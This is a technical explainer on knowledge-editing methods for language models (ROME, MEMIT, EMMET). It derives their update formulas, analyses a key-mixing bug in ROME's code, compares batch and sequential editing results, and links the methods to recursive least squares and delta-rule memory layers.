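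The damage that ROME does even with C partly explains the fading. In the main experiment of Lin and colleagues, the unedited model answered 49.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. With ROME using C, accuracy was 50.2% after 10 edits, 20.6% after 20 and 19.0% after 100. Each question has five options, so by 20 edits the model was doing no better than guessing, and C had little accuracy left to preserve on that benchmark. The test suits the purpose of C, which is to preserve the layer's outputs on text in general, but it doesn't show whether C protects subjects that resemble the edited one.

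Oskin ran the other direct test, on the small model where leaving out C⁻¹ made an edit promote its target about seventy times as much on unrelated text. Oskin picked random pairs of common tokens, A and B, and tried to make the model predict B after A, which is a simpler task than changing a fact about a named subject.

In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, the benefit of C was only a few points on neighboring and unrelated prompts. This result isn't directly comparable to Oskin's factor of seventy, which describes how far the target token moves on average. The LLaDA scores count only the prompts where the leak is large enough to change which answer ranks higher, so even a large reduction in a small leak would barely affect them.

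Oskin also varied v* while keeping C⁻¹. The vector found by the usual search put the target token in first place but raised the model's loss on held-out text by 0.611 nats, equivalent to an 84% rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Oskin then replaced that vector with the direction the model's final layer uses to score the target token, which requires no search. This brought the target into the top ten and raised the loss by 0.068 nats, or a 7% rise in perplexity.

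The two edits aren't equally strong, so some of the difference may simply come from the larger change needed to rank first. But the algebra gives a reason to expect v* to matter this much. The minimum disturbance is ‖r‖²/s, and C affects only s. If the search returns a value far from the layer's current output, r is long and the disturbance is large, even with the best possible row vector.

### Writing into a single hidden unit

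Oskin's main alternative to the rank-one edit is to replace the input and output weights of whichever hidden unit in a layer is least active on ordinary text. The new input weights make the unit respond to token A, and the new output column points in the direction that raises the score of token B. Oskin computes both from the model's weights and average activations, without gradient descent or a second-moment matrix.

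The weakest setting that worked moved B from rank 578 to rank 1 where A occurred. Elsewhere, B's rank was almost unchanged, going from 778 to 782. Held-out loss rose from 3.173 to 3.181 nats. These figures come from 1,176 trials with seven token pairs, twelve depths and seven strengths.

At layer 10, the single-unit edit required 0.0016 nats to bring the target into the top ten, while the rank-one edit with C⁻¹ and the simpler v* required 0.0681, about forty times as much. The rank-one edit also had a larger effect on other text, where it multiplied the target's rank by 0.81, which promoted it, while the single-unit edit multiplied it by 1.02. Oskin repeated the comparison of nats on five models with different activation functions, and the rank-one edit required 9 to 72 times as many nats as the single-unit edit.

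It may seem strange that any edit can beat one with a provably minimal disturbance. The explanation is that the guarantee covers changes to W alone. Suppose we left the input weights as they were and changed only column u of W. The row vector would then be zero except at entry u, and the disturbance would be

‖r‖² C_uu / (k*_u)²,

where C_uu is the diagonal entry of C for that unit and k*_u is the unit's activation in the edited key. This edit is one of the candidates that the ROME formula has already beaten, so its disturbance can't be below ‖r‖²/s. The single-unit edit escapes the limit by also changing a row of Wᵢₙ, which changes the keys themselves. Afterwards the unit is active mainly at A, so its column in W has little effect anywhere else.

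The factor of forty may be too high. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure of 0.0016 nats is for a version with an additional threshold that keeps the unit inactive away from A. Without the threshold, the figure is 0.0032 nats, which would halve the advantage. Oskin counted an edit as successful if the target reached the top ten after A, wasn't promoted elsewhere, and held-out loss rose by less than 10%. On the main model, 25% of attempts succeeded without the threshold and 75% with it.

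Each such edit uses up a spare unit, which a rank-one edit doesn't need. The experiments also cover only single tokens in models with GPT-2 small's architecture. A name such as "Space Needle", whose meaning the model assembles over several tokens and layers, may be harder for one unit to detect. Oskin considers the two methods complementary and recommends keeping the C⁻¹ term wherever a single unit can't easily be kept inactive on other inputs.

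### What happens when the code mixes two keys

The guarantees hold only if the same k* appears throughout the formula. Suppose instead that a key a sets the direction of the row vector, while another key b appears in the residual and the denominator:

Δ = r(C⁻¹a)ᵀ / (aᵀC⁻¹b), where r = v* − Wb.

Multiplying by b gives Δb = r, so b still returns v* and a check of the constraint would find nothing wrong. But the disturbance tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is now

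‖r‖² (aᵀC⁻¹a) / (aᵀC⁻¹b)²,

which grows without limit as the denominator aᵀC⁻¹b approaches zero. The best edit for b would have a disturbance of ‖r‖²/(bᵀC⁻¹b). Dividing one by the other shows that the mixture multiplies the disturbance by 1/cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a and b after whitening. At 20 degrees the factor is only 1.13, but at 60 degrees it is 4, and at 85 degrees it is about 132.

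In the running example, where C has diagonal entries 4 and 1, let a be (1, 1) and b be (2, −0.4). Then aᵀC⁻¹b is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the row vector is (2.5, 10). The output for b changes by exactly r, because 5 − 4 = 1, but the outputs for the old keys (2, 0) and (0, 1) change by 5r and 10r, for a total disturbance of 125‖r‖². The best edit for b has a total disturbance of 0.86‖r‖².

ROME's released code contains this error. In EasyEdit's copy, *compute u* averages the keys from the prefixed texts and multiplies the average by C⁻¹, so a is the averaged key. *compute v* uses the key from the bare prompt in both the residual and the denominator, so that key is b. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reported the same mixture in the original implementation, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) identified it independently.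 The code may use b because the search for v* starts from the layer's output on the bare prompt. With b in the residual, r is exactly the change that the search found.

Yang and colleagues compared edits that ruin the model with 1,000 ordinary ones. On GPT-2 XL, the average size of the denominator was 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for the ordinary ones. The corresponding averages were 0.04 and 12.78 on GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 on Llama-2-7B. The code rescales C⁻¹a to length one before computing the denominator, which doesn't affect the edit but probably puts these numbers on a different scale from s. The rest of the formula differed far less between the groups, by a factor of about two on GPT-2 XL.

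In nearly all the harmful edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In these models, the key for a first token is very different from the key for the same word after a prefix. Llama-2-7B avoids this problem because its tokenizer always puts a special token before the prompt. The edits that harm Llama-2-7B come from 21 of the 21,919 records in CounterFact. Their subjects end in a period, and the cause of the harm is unknown.

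One such edit could raise GPT-2 XL's perplexity from about 69 to as much as 26,000. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity after any of these edits was 70.7.

For most subjects a and b are similar enough that the mixture does little harm, which helps explain how ROME could score so well in 2022. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 single edits on GPT-2 XL with each version of the code:

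| Keys in the formula | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as released | 99.9 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| Averaged key throughout | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 |
| Bare-prompt key throughout | 99.7 | 88.7 | 76.3 |

Correcting the formula barely changes the average scores. The table also offers some evidence for averaging k* over prefixes, which scores about 7 points higher on rewordings than using the bare prompt alone.

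On GPT-J, they report a larger improvement from using the averaged key throughout, from 96.3 to 99.1 on paraphrase and from 75.8 to 80.6 on neighborhood. But their GPT-J scores for the released code are almost the same as their scores for GPT-2 XL, and lower than the 99.1 and 78.9 that Meng and colleagues obtained with ROME on GPT-J in 2022. Compared with those 2022 scores, the correction adds 1.7 points on neighborhood and nothing on paraphrase.

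Using the averaged key throughout restores both guarantees for a, but the bare prompt still produces b. The edit changes the output there by

r · (aᵀC⁻¹b) / (aᵀC⁻¹a),

so the same small number that made the mixed edit far too strong now makes the corrected one far too weak. When Yang and colleagues repeated the harmful edits with consistent keys, the new fact appeared on its own prompt in only 5% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 31% on GPT-J and 19% on Llama-2-7B. Putting one of the random prefixes in front of the test prompt raised these figures to 100%, 100% and 91%. The formula had stored the new value correctly, but under a key that the bare prompt didn't produce. To make such an edit work both with and without a prefix, the matrix would have to return suitable values for a and b separately. That takes two constraints, and in general an update of rank two.

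## How do ROME, MEMIT and EMMET come from one objective?

ROME writes one fact at a time, so writing a thousand facts means applying its formula a thousand times, each time to the matrix left by the previous edit. MEMIT and EMMET write a whole batch of facts in one step. ROME and MEMIT both date from 2022, and people largely regarded them as different algorithms until Gupta and colleagues derived both from a single objective in 2024. ROME writes one fact exactly and MEMIT writes many approximately, so Gupta and colleagues introduced EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing algorithm for Transformers) to write many facts exactly.

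For a batch of E facts, put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K_E and the new values as the columns of V_E. The residuals are then the columns of R = V_E − WK_E. As before, K₀ holds the keys whose outputs should stay the same, and C = K₀K₀ᵀ. The preservation term is ‖ΔK₀‖² in all three methods, and they differ in how they handle memorization:

- ROME minimizes ‖ΔK₀‖² subject to Δk* = r.
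- EMMET minimizes ‖ΔK₀‖² subject to ΔK_E = R, which is one constraint like ROME's for every fact in the batch.
- MEMIT minimizes λ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK_E − R‖² with no constraint at all. The positive number λ sets how much a change to an old output costs relative to an error in a new one.

### Solving for a batch

EMMET's derivation follows ROME's, with one column of Lagrange multipliers per fact. Collect these columns in a matrix Λ. Setting the derivative of ½‖ΔK₀‖² − ⟨Λ, ΔK_E − R⟩ to zero gives ΔC = ΛK_Eᵀ, so Δ = ΛK_EᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then requires R = ΛD, where

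D = K_EᵀC⁻¹K_E,

and if D has an inverse, the solution is

Δ = R D⁻¹ K_EᵀC⁻¹.

With one fact, K_E is k*, R is r and D is the number s, so this is the ROME formula. With E facts, Δ can have rank up to E. Entry (i, j) of D is the dot product of the whitened keys of facts i and j. D⁻¹ removes the overlaps between these keys, so each row of D⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹ has inner product 1 with its own fact's key and 0 with the other keys. The pseudoinverse removed crosstalk in Kohonen's memory in the same way. The total disturbance is tr(RD⁻¹Rᵀ), which is ‖r‖²/s when there is one fact.

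D has an inverse only if the new keys are linearly independent. Editing two facts about the same subject violates this condition because a key identifies only the subject. For example, the Space Needle's location and its architect would share one key but require two different values. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking for dependent keys before editing and dropping the facts concerned. Writing too many facts also makes the keys dependent. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 facts can have independent keys. At exactly that number, the constraints determine Δ completely, and C no longer affects the edit.

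For MEMIT, setting the derivative to zero gives λΔC + (ΔK_E − R)K_Eᵀ = 0, and therefore

Δ = R K_Eᵀ(λC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹.

This matrix is invertible whenever C is, regardless of how many facts are in the batch or how similar their keys are. If two facts have the same key k but different residuals r₁ and r₂, MEMIT changes the output for k by (r₁ + r₂)s/(λ + 2s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. For small λ, this is close to the average of the two residuals. The average is a sensible least-squares compromise, but it may not make the model output either fact.

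### MEMIT with one edit

For a single fact, MEMIT has to invert λC + k*k*ᵀ, which is an invertible matrix plus a rank-one matrix. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of such a sum:

(λC + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹/λ − C⁻¹k*k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (λ(λ + s)).

Multiplying on the left by k*ᵀ turns the right-hand side into k*ᵀC⁻¹/λ times 1 − s/(λ + s), or k*ᵀC⁻¹/(λ + s). The MEMIT update is therefore

Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (λ + s) = [s/(λ + s)] × the ROME update.

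Given the same k*, v* and C, MEMIT makes a smaller version of ROME's edit. As λ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and MEMIT's edit approaches ROME's. In the running example, where C has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and k* = (1, 1), s is 1.25. With λ = 1, the factor is about 0.56, so the row vector shrinks from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.11, 0.44). The output for k* moves 56% of the way to v*, and the total disturbance falls from 0.80‖r‖² to 0.25‖r‖².

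Multiplying C by a constant c does not change ROME's update, but in MEMIT it divides s by c, so the factor becomes s/(cλ + s), just as if λ had been multiplied by c. A value of λ therefore has meaning only if we know whether C is a sum or an average. Meng and colleagues use the average E[kkᵀ] and set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. A memory that held n typical keys would have a second-moment matrix of nE[kkᵀ], so their setting for GPT-J is equivalent to assuming that the layer stores 15,000 old keys, each as important as one new fact. That is far fewer than the roughly 44 million tokens from which they estimate the average.

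A λ of 15,000 is comparable in size to s. When C is an average, the mean of s on GPT-J equals the key length, 16,384. For an edited key with this mean value, MEMIT would deliver only 52% of the residual in a single layer. Subjects' last tokens are rarer than the commas and function words that fill ordinary text, so their s is probably higher and the shortfall smaller.

When Meng and colleagues increased λ, neighborhood scores and fluency rose steadily while efficacy and paraphrase scores fell, as expected from the factor. The summary score was highest when λ was around 10,000.

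### Single edits in a single layer

MEMIT normally edits several layers and ROME edits one, so published comparisons mixed the effect of the update rule with the effect of the number of layers. Gupta and colleagues separated the two by restricting both methods to the same layer (layer 17 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in the other two models) and making 1,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time. They used the corrected version of ROME, which has the averaged key throughout. They also ran both methods with each edit spread over several layers. The table gives the summary scores.

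| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one layer | 89.57 | 92.34 | 91.69 |
| MEMIT, one layer | 89.51 | 92.34 | 90.86 |
| ROME, several layers | 89.93 | 92.35 | 90.60 |
| MEMIT, several layers | 89.87 | 92.31 | 90.63 |

For single edits, the algebra makes the similarity they call "uncanny" almost unavoidable. Apart from any differences in how the two programs search for v*, the one-layer comparison tests the same edit at two strengths. Close scores mean either that s/(λ + s) was near 1 or that these fairly lenient tests did not detect the difference.

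The gap is largest on Llama-2-7B, where MEMIT's component scores look like those of a weaker edit. Its paraphrase score is five points lower than ROME's (91.7 against 96.7), and its neighborhood score is two points higher (82.8 against 80.8). *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports no such gap on Llama-3-8B. ROME scored 94.15 and MEMIT 94.10 when both edited layer 1, the best of the model's 32 layers for editing.

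With small numbers of edits on GPT-J, ROME did better than MEMIT on rewordings and slightly worse on neighboring subjects. Meng and colleagues thought ROME's hard constraint was the likely reason. For a single edit, however, the constraint affects only the strength of the edit, and an editor could get the same result from MEMIT by lowering λ or by multiplying the residual by (λ + s)/s beforehand. Their comparison also edited one layer with ROME and six with MEMIT, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

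### Spreading an edit over several layers

The multi-layer part of MEMIT is a separate procedure wrapped around the formula. It works with ROME and EMMET too, and MEMIT works without it. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues edit layers 3 to 8, a range that they chose by measuring which MLPs contribute to recalling facts. First they search for a target z for the token's whole representation after the last of these layers, L. Then they go through the layers in ascending order. At layer l they run the model again, measure the gap that remains between z and the current representation h at layer L, and write the residual

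(z − h) / (L − l + 1)

into that layer's matrix. They rerun the model because each edit changes the keys of the layers above it.

The divisor counts the layers still to come, including the present one. If every layer delivered its residual in full, and the layers in between passed the change along unaltered, the shares would be equal. The first of six layers would close a sixth of the gap, the second would close a fifth of the remaining five sixths, and so on. (The spreading formula that Gupta and colleagues print for ROME lacks the divisor. This is probably a misprint, since without it the first layer would try to make the whole change.)

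Under the same simplification, spreading the edit across layers also makes up for some of MEMIT's reduced strength, because each later layer's update is computed from the gap that remains after the earlier ones. If the factor s/(λ + s) is one half in every layer, editing one layer closes half of the gap, and editing six closes 77% of it.

The stated reason for spreading the edit over several layers is that smaller weight changes are more robust. If n layers have the same s and each delivers r/n, the disturbance formula gives ‖r‖²/(n²s) for each layer, so the total is 1/n of what a single layer would cause. But the disturbances from different layers add up within a token's representation. If the same unrelated tokens resemble the edited subject in every layer, the errors point the same way and most of the benefit disappears. The benefit is greatest when different layers disturb different tokens.

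In the table above, spreading the update across layers has almost no effect on single edits. It matters more for large batches. Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT could edit a single layer to write up to 1,024 facts at once in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama-2-7B. For larger batches, editing several layers gave better results in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2-7B. When Meng and colleagues tried five sets of layers in GPT-J, editing more layers improved efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, while editing late layers did considerably worse.

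### Batches of up to 10,000 facts

MEMIT's main result in 2022 was writing 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J in one batch. Meng and colleagues measured an efficacy of 98.9, a paraphrase score of 88.6 and a neighborhood score of 73.7, down from 83.5 before editing. GPT-NeoX's summary score was slightly lower than GPT-J's, at 82.0 compared with 85.8.

Gupta and colleagues compared EMMET and MEMIT on CounterFact and zsRE at seven batch sizes from 4 to 10,000. With one edited layer, the two methods perform almost the same, with MEMIT slightly ahead on Llama-2-7B. With several edited layers, EMMET is slightly ahead on that model. Each result is an average over a few separate batches, except at batch size 10,000, where it comes from a single batch.

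*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, from the same research group, reports scores for batches of up to 1,024 edits spread over several layers. In the table, EMMET's summary score comes first and MEMIT's second. Both methods use the full sample for C.

| Facts per batch | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6 / 83.6 | 89.7 / 90.9 | 80.8 / 79.0 |
| 16 | 88.6 / 85.0 | 90.9 / 91.4 | 92.1 / 84.6 |
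| 64 | 88.2 / 86.3 | 91.2 / 91.7 | 90.2 / 81.4 |
| 256 | 85.0 / 84.2 | 89.8 / 90.2 | 82.5 / 77.6 |
| 1,024 | 81.4 / 82.3 | 87.8 / 88.7 | 78.9 / 78.3 |

(For single MEMIT edits on GPT-J, *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* prints 86.3, which doesn't match its own component scores. Their harmonic mean is 90.9.)

On GPT-J the methods are never much more than a point apart. On Llama-2-7B EMMET leads by seven to nine points at batch sizes of 16 and 64, almost entirely because of its neighborhood scores. This lead is weak evidence that the constraints help, because EMMET's neighborhood score on that model rises from 59.0 for single edits to 82.9 for batches of 16, and writing more facts at once shouldn't make an edit more specific. The choice of facts may account for part of the jump, since the result for batches of 16 covers only 160 edits, compared with 1,000 for single edits.

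Earlier work had shown that edited models get worse at tasks unrelated to the edits. Gupta and colleagues suspected that MEMIT's approximate memorization was the cause, and designed EMMET partly to test this. They wrote five separate batches of 256 facts into Llama-2-7B with each method, then tested the model on sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, natural language inference and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Both methods damaged the model to a similar degree. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a stronger constraint does not make editing more accurate, and that methods based on this objective may be close to their limit.

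### Was EMMET exact in these tests?

The conclusion depends on EMMET actually enforcing its constraints, and in the experiments it probably didn't. Gupta and colleagues found that D was often ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue was many times its smallest, so that computing D⁻¹ magnified rounding errors. They therefore replaced D with D + αI and chose α = 0.1 after trying several values. The stabilized update is

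Δ = R(D + αI)⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹.

This is the MEMIT solution with λ = α. The proof takes one line. Multiply K_EᵀC⁻¹ on the right by αC + K_EK_Eᵀ:

K_EᵀC⁻¹(αC + K_EK_Eᵀ) = αK_Eᵀ + DK_Eᵀ = (D + αI)K_Eᵀ.

Multiplying both ends by (D + αI)⁻¹ on the left and by (αC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹ on the right gives

(D + αI)⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹ = K_Eᵀ(αC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹,

and putting R in front of both sides gives stabilized EMMET on the left and MEMIT on the right. With one edit, this is the Sherman–Morrison result again.

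The stabilized method gives ΔK_E = R(D + αI)⁻¹D rather than the exact ΔK_E = R. Along an eigenvector of D with eigenvalue δ, it delivers a fraction δ/(δ + α) of the residuals, which is nearly everything when δ is much larger than α and very little when δ is much smaller. The exact and approximate constraints therefore differ most when several facts in the batch have nearly the same key after whitening, because this makes some eigenvalues of D small.

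In the running example, let C have the diagonal entries 4 and 1, and let the two new keys be (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). The eigenvalues of D are then about 2.3 and 0.001. Suppose the first key's output has to change by +1 in some entry and the second key's by −1. The only row vector that achieves this is (−19, 20), which disturbs the old outputs by a total of 1,844. With the stabilizer set to α = 0.1, the row vector is about (−0.20, 0.25) and the total disturbance falls to 0.21, but the two outputs change by only +0.05 and +0.03, so both edits are effectively lost.

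If both outputs have to change by +1, the same stabilizer barely weakens the edits. The outputs change by 0.996 and 0.92, with a disturbance of 0.79, compared with 4 for the exact solution. The stabilized method mainly loses the ability to write different values under similar keys.

The scale of C in the released code determines how close the experiments came to exactness. For a single GPT-J edit with the average value of s, adding 0.1 to s leaves 99.999% of the edit if C is the plain average. If the average is multiplied by MEMIT's weight of 15,000, s is about 1.09 and 92% remains. If C were a sum over 44 million tokens, less than 0.4% would remain, which the high efficacy scores practically rule out. In a large batch, the smallest eigenvalues of D can be far below s, so an α that is harmless for one edit can still suppress part of the batch.

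Another finding in the same paper suggests that the stabilizer αI had a noticeable effect. In the exact EMMET formula, the weight λ on the preservation term has no effect. Replacing C with λC multiplies D⁻¹ by λ and divides K_EᵀC⁻¹ by λ, so λ cancels, just as the scale of C cancels in ROME. But when Gupta and colleagues varied this weight for both methods, EMMET reached the same peak score as MEMIT on each of the three models only with a larger weight. They reason that a stronger memorization constraint needs a stronger preservation term to balance it. Apart from rounding errors, though, EMMET's scores could vary with the weight only because of αI.

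Replacing C with λC in the identity shows that stabilized EMMET with weight λ is equivalent to MEMIT with weight αλ. For α = 0.1, EMMET at any weight matches MEMIT at a tenth of that weight, so the two curves should have the same shape and peak height, with EMMET's peak at ten times MEMIT's weight. This equivalence is enough to explain why the two methods have similar batch scores and do similar damage to other abilities.

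No update could fit the largest batches in GPT-2 XL exactly. Ten thousand keys with 6,400 entries each can't be linearly independent, so D is singular and the constraints generally contradict one another. EMMET could write such a batch only because of the stabilizer.

Gupta and colleagues explain the lack of any gain differently. They argue that k* is only approximate because it is an averaged key, so there is little point in attaching the new value to it with perfect accuracy. This is reasonable, and it fits the earlier finding that a correctly written edit can fail on its own bare prompt. But we can't determine from their experiments whether it is right, because none of them includes a method known to be exact.

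The identity can also reduce computation. Meng and colleagues report that once they have the target vectors, the slowest step in MEMIT is inverting a large square matrix, 16,384 by 16,384 for GPT-J, which changes with every batch. The other side of the identity needs only the stored C⁻¹ and the inverse of an E by E matrix, which is 100 by 100 for a batch of 100 facts. The saving disappears as the number of facts approaches the key length, and this form relies on an accurate C⁻¹.

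### Does exactness help at all?

Some evidence suggests that EMMET's edits are stronger than MEMIT's at the usual settings. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured the average probability that edited models give to the new facts. On GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, it was 0.98, 0.92 and 0.99 with EMMET, and 0.65, 0.75 and 0.77 with MEMIT. The researchers regard the high values as overfitting, because the unedited models gave probabilities of only 0.39 to 0.52 to facts they had already learned.

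The closest thing to a test of exact constraints in large batches is a pair of parameter sweeps on Llama-3-8B. Yoon and colleagues used batches of 1,024 facts and varied MEMIT's λ and a constant in EMMET that they also call lambda but don't define. The EMMET constant can't be the weight on C, because the sweep includes zero, and C multiplied by zero has no inverse. It is more likely a stabilizer added to one of the matrices, in which case zero gives the exact formula.

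| Setting | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET, constant 0 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 53.5 | 74.2 |
| MEMIT, λ = 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT, λ = 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT, λ = 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1,000,000 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 |

EMMET at zero is close to MEMIT with a small λ, as it should be if exact memorization is the limit of MEMIT as λ goes to zero. MEMIT's scores are also nearly the same at 100 and 1,000 as at 10,000. (For λ = 1 and λ = 10, the published table repeats the scores for single edits, which is presumably a copying error. The text also gives the chosen value as 5e-4, where the table has 5 × 10⁴.)

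Raising λ to 50,000 improves the neighborhood score by 20 points. Surprisingly, it also improves efficacy, even though each fact is memorized less exactly. This is probably because satisfying 1,024 constraints requires changes to the matrix large enough to damage the model's predictions in general, including those for the edited facts. The rise in fluency score from 537 at λ = 10,000 to 611 at λ = 50,000 is consistent with this explanation.

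If zero does mean the exact formula, exact constraints score about 12 points lower here than a well-chosen λ. This conclusion is stronger than the one Gupta and colleagues drew, and it rests on one model, one edited layer and one batch size. There is no comparable drop for a single edit, because ROME's exact constraint and a small λ produce almost the same matrix.

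## What changes when edits accumulate or preservation is made strict?

MEMIT and EMMET write many facts at once, but someone who maintains a model usually learns of outdated facts a few at a time. Each edit then starts from the matrix that the previous one produced. Suppose a ROME edit has made the layer return v₁ for the key k₁, and another edit now writes a value for k₂. Let r₂ be the residual of this second edit, computed from the already edited matrix. The second edit changes the output for k₁ by

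r₂ · (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂).

Unless the two keys are orthogonal after whitening, the layer no longer returns exactly v₁ for k₁.

In the running example, C has diagonal entries 4 and 1, and the first edit has key k₁ = (1, 1). If the second edit has key k₂ = (1, 0), then C⁻¹k₂ is (0.25, 0), the denominator is 0.25, and the row vector is (1, 0). The inner product of this row vector with k₁ is 1, so the second edit shifts the output for the first subject by all of r₂.

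Most pairs of keys overlap far less than this, but small shifts add up. Suppose the later edits have keys like those of random tokens, and residuals of equal length in unrelated directions. After n of these edits, the output for k₁ has moved by about √(n/s) times the length of one residual. In GPT-2 XL, where s averages 6,400, the shift is about 12.5% of that length after 100 edits and 50% after 1,600.

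Real edits interfere much sooner than the estimate above suggests. Eskandar and colleagues wrote facts from zsRE into Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. With ROME, the model's accuracy on the edited prompts was 99% after one edit, 61% after ten and 8% after 100. The share of unrelated prompts with unchanged answers fell from 96% to 41% and then 2%. With MEMIT, accuracy after 100 edits was 3%. The estimate is probably too optimistic because edited keys all come from the ends of names, so they resemble one another more than random tokens do. It also doesn't account for what the later layers do with the changed outputs.

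According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a model declines in two phases as edits accumulate. First, it gradually loses earlier edits and its ability to do other tasks. Then it abruptly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work.

### Adding the written keys to C

ROME does not specifically protect an edited fact from later edits, because C is computed from a fixed sample of text. The simplest remedy is to replace C with C + k₁k₁ᵀ before the second edit, which adds k₁ to the keys to preserve. In the example, this matrix has the rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). The row vector for k₂ becomes (1, −0.5), so the second edit shifts the output for k₁ by half of r₂ instead of all of it.

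Giving k₁ more weight reduces the shift further. If we add w copies of k₁k₁ᵀ, the row vector is (1, −w/(1 + w)) and the shift is r₂/(1 + w). We can also require the second edit to write the new value for k₂ and leave the output for k₁ unchanged. The row vector must then have inner product 1 with k₂ and 0 with k₁, and the only such vector is (1, −1).

| Treatment of k₁ | Row vector | Shift at k₁ | Disturbance of the original keys |
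|---|---|---|---|
| C stays fixed | (1, 0) | r₂ | 4‖r₂‖² |
| One copy added to C | (1, −0.5) | 0.5r₂ | 4.25‖r₂‖² |
| Nine copies added to C | (1, −0.9) | 0.1r₂ | 4.81‖r₂‖² |
| Exact constraint | (1, −1) | 0 | 5‖r₂‖² |

The last column covers the originally stored keys, (2, 0) and (0, 1). Protecting the first edit makes the second edit disturb them more, because the fixed C already disturbed them as little as possible.

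If each ROME edit must exactly preserve the target values of all earlier edited keys, a series of edits produces the same matrix as one exact EMMET batch with the same keys and target values. The total change satisfies every constraint, and its rows are combinations of the vectors C⁻¹kᵢ. Only the EMMET solution has both properties. The series therefore also has EMMET's limits, including the ceiling of 6,400 facts in GPT-2 XL.

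Once edited keys are added to C, its scale matters, as it does in MEMIT. When k₁ and k₂ overlap only slightly, adding one copy of k₁k₁ᵀ to C divides the shift that writing k₂ causes in the output for k₁ by about 1 + s₁, where s₁ = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁. If C is an average over the sampled tokens, s₁ is typically about 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, so one copy protects the first fact almost completely. Using a sum over 44 million tokens instead reduces s₁ to about 0.00015, and one copy then has almost no effect.

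### Recursive least squares and the delta rule

Updating C after every write is part of recursive least squares, a standard algorithm for fitting a matrix to key-value pairs that arrive one at a time. For each new pair, the algorithm adds

r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

to the matrix and kkᵀ to C. The first step is MEMIT's update for a single fact with λ = 1. A series of such steps gives the same result as writing all the pairs in one MEMIT batch. After one step, the objective is a constant plus the squared distance from the current solution, measured with C + kkᵀ in place of C. The updated C thus contains everything that later steps need to know about the earlier pairs, and the algorithm can discard them.

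There is no need to invert C again after each write either. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives

(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ − C⁻¹kkᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k).

If we delete the 1 from both denominators, the write becomes a ROME edit, and the matrix that replaces C⁻¹ maps k to zero. Later edits then cannot change the output for k, so this is the version with exact constraints. ROME with one copy of k₁k₁ᵀ added to C falls between this version and the one that keeps the 1s, because it writes each pair exactly but only partly protects it from later edits.

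Dropping C gives the delta rule, which adds ηrkᵀ for some step size η. With η = 1/‖k‖², it writes the pair exactly and matches ROME's update with C = I. The delta rule doesn't use any information about earlier keys, so a new write interferes with any earlier key that overlaps the new one, however often that earlier key has appeared.

Some recent language models have layers that use these rules to write a key-value pair into a matrix at every token, so the matrix serves as a memory of the text so far. DeltaNet, for example, uses the delta rule. In *Memory by Design*, Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026) derive a layer that also carries a covariance matrix, which plays the role of C⁻¹ and shrinks along directions that earlier writes have used. They prove that resetting this covariance to a multiple of the identity at each step turns their layer into the delta rule.

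One measure of interference is the change in the layer's output for another key divided by the change for the key being written. For unit-length keys, the delta rule fixes this ratio at the keys' dot product. In a two-dimensional example with a dot product of about 0.77, when the layer carried its covariance from one write to the next, repeated writes at one key reduced the ratio for a later write at the other to about 0.25.

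To test this in trained networks, the researchers paired each target key with a distractor key and wrote repeatedly to the target, then to the distractor. With an overlap of 0.98 and 64 distractor writes, the network still recalled 65.0% of the target values when it carried the full covariance, and 33.9% when it kept only the diagonal. Accuracy with the delta rule and with two purely additive rules fell to nearly zero. Both the overlap and the number of writes were larger than in training. The researchers supplied the keys directly, so the networks couldn't learn to keep them apart. Someone editing a model has a similar limitation, because the model determines the keys.

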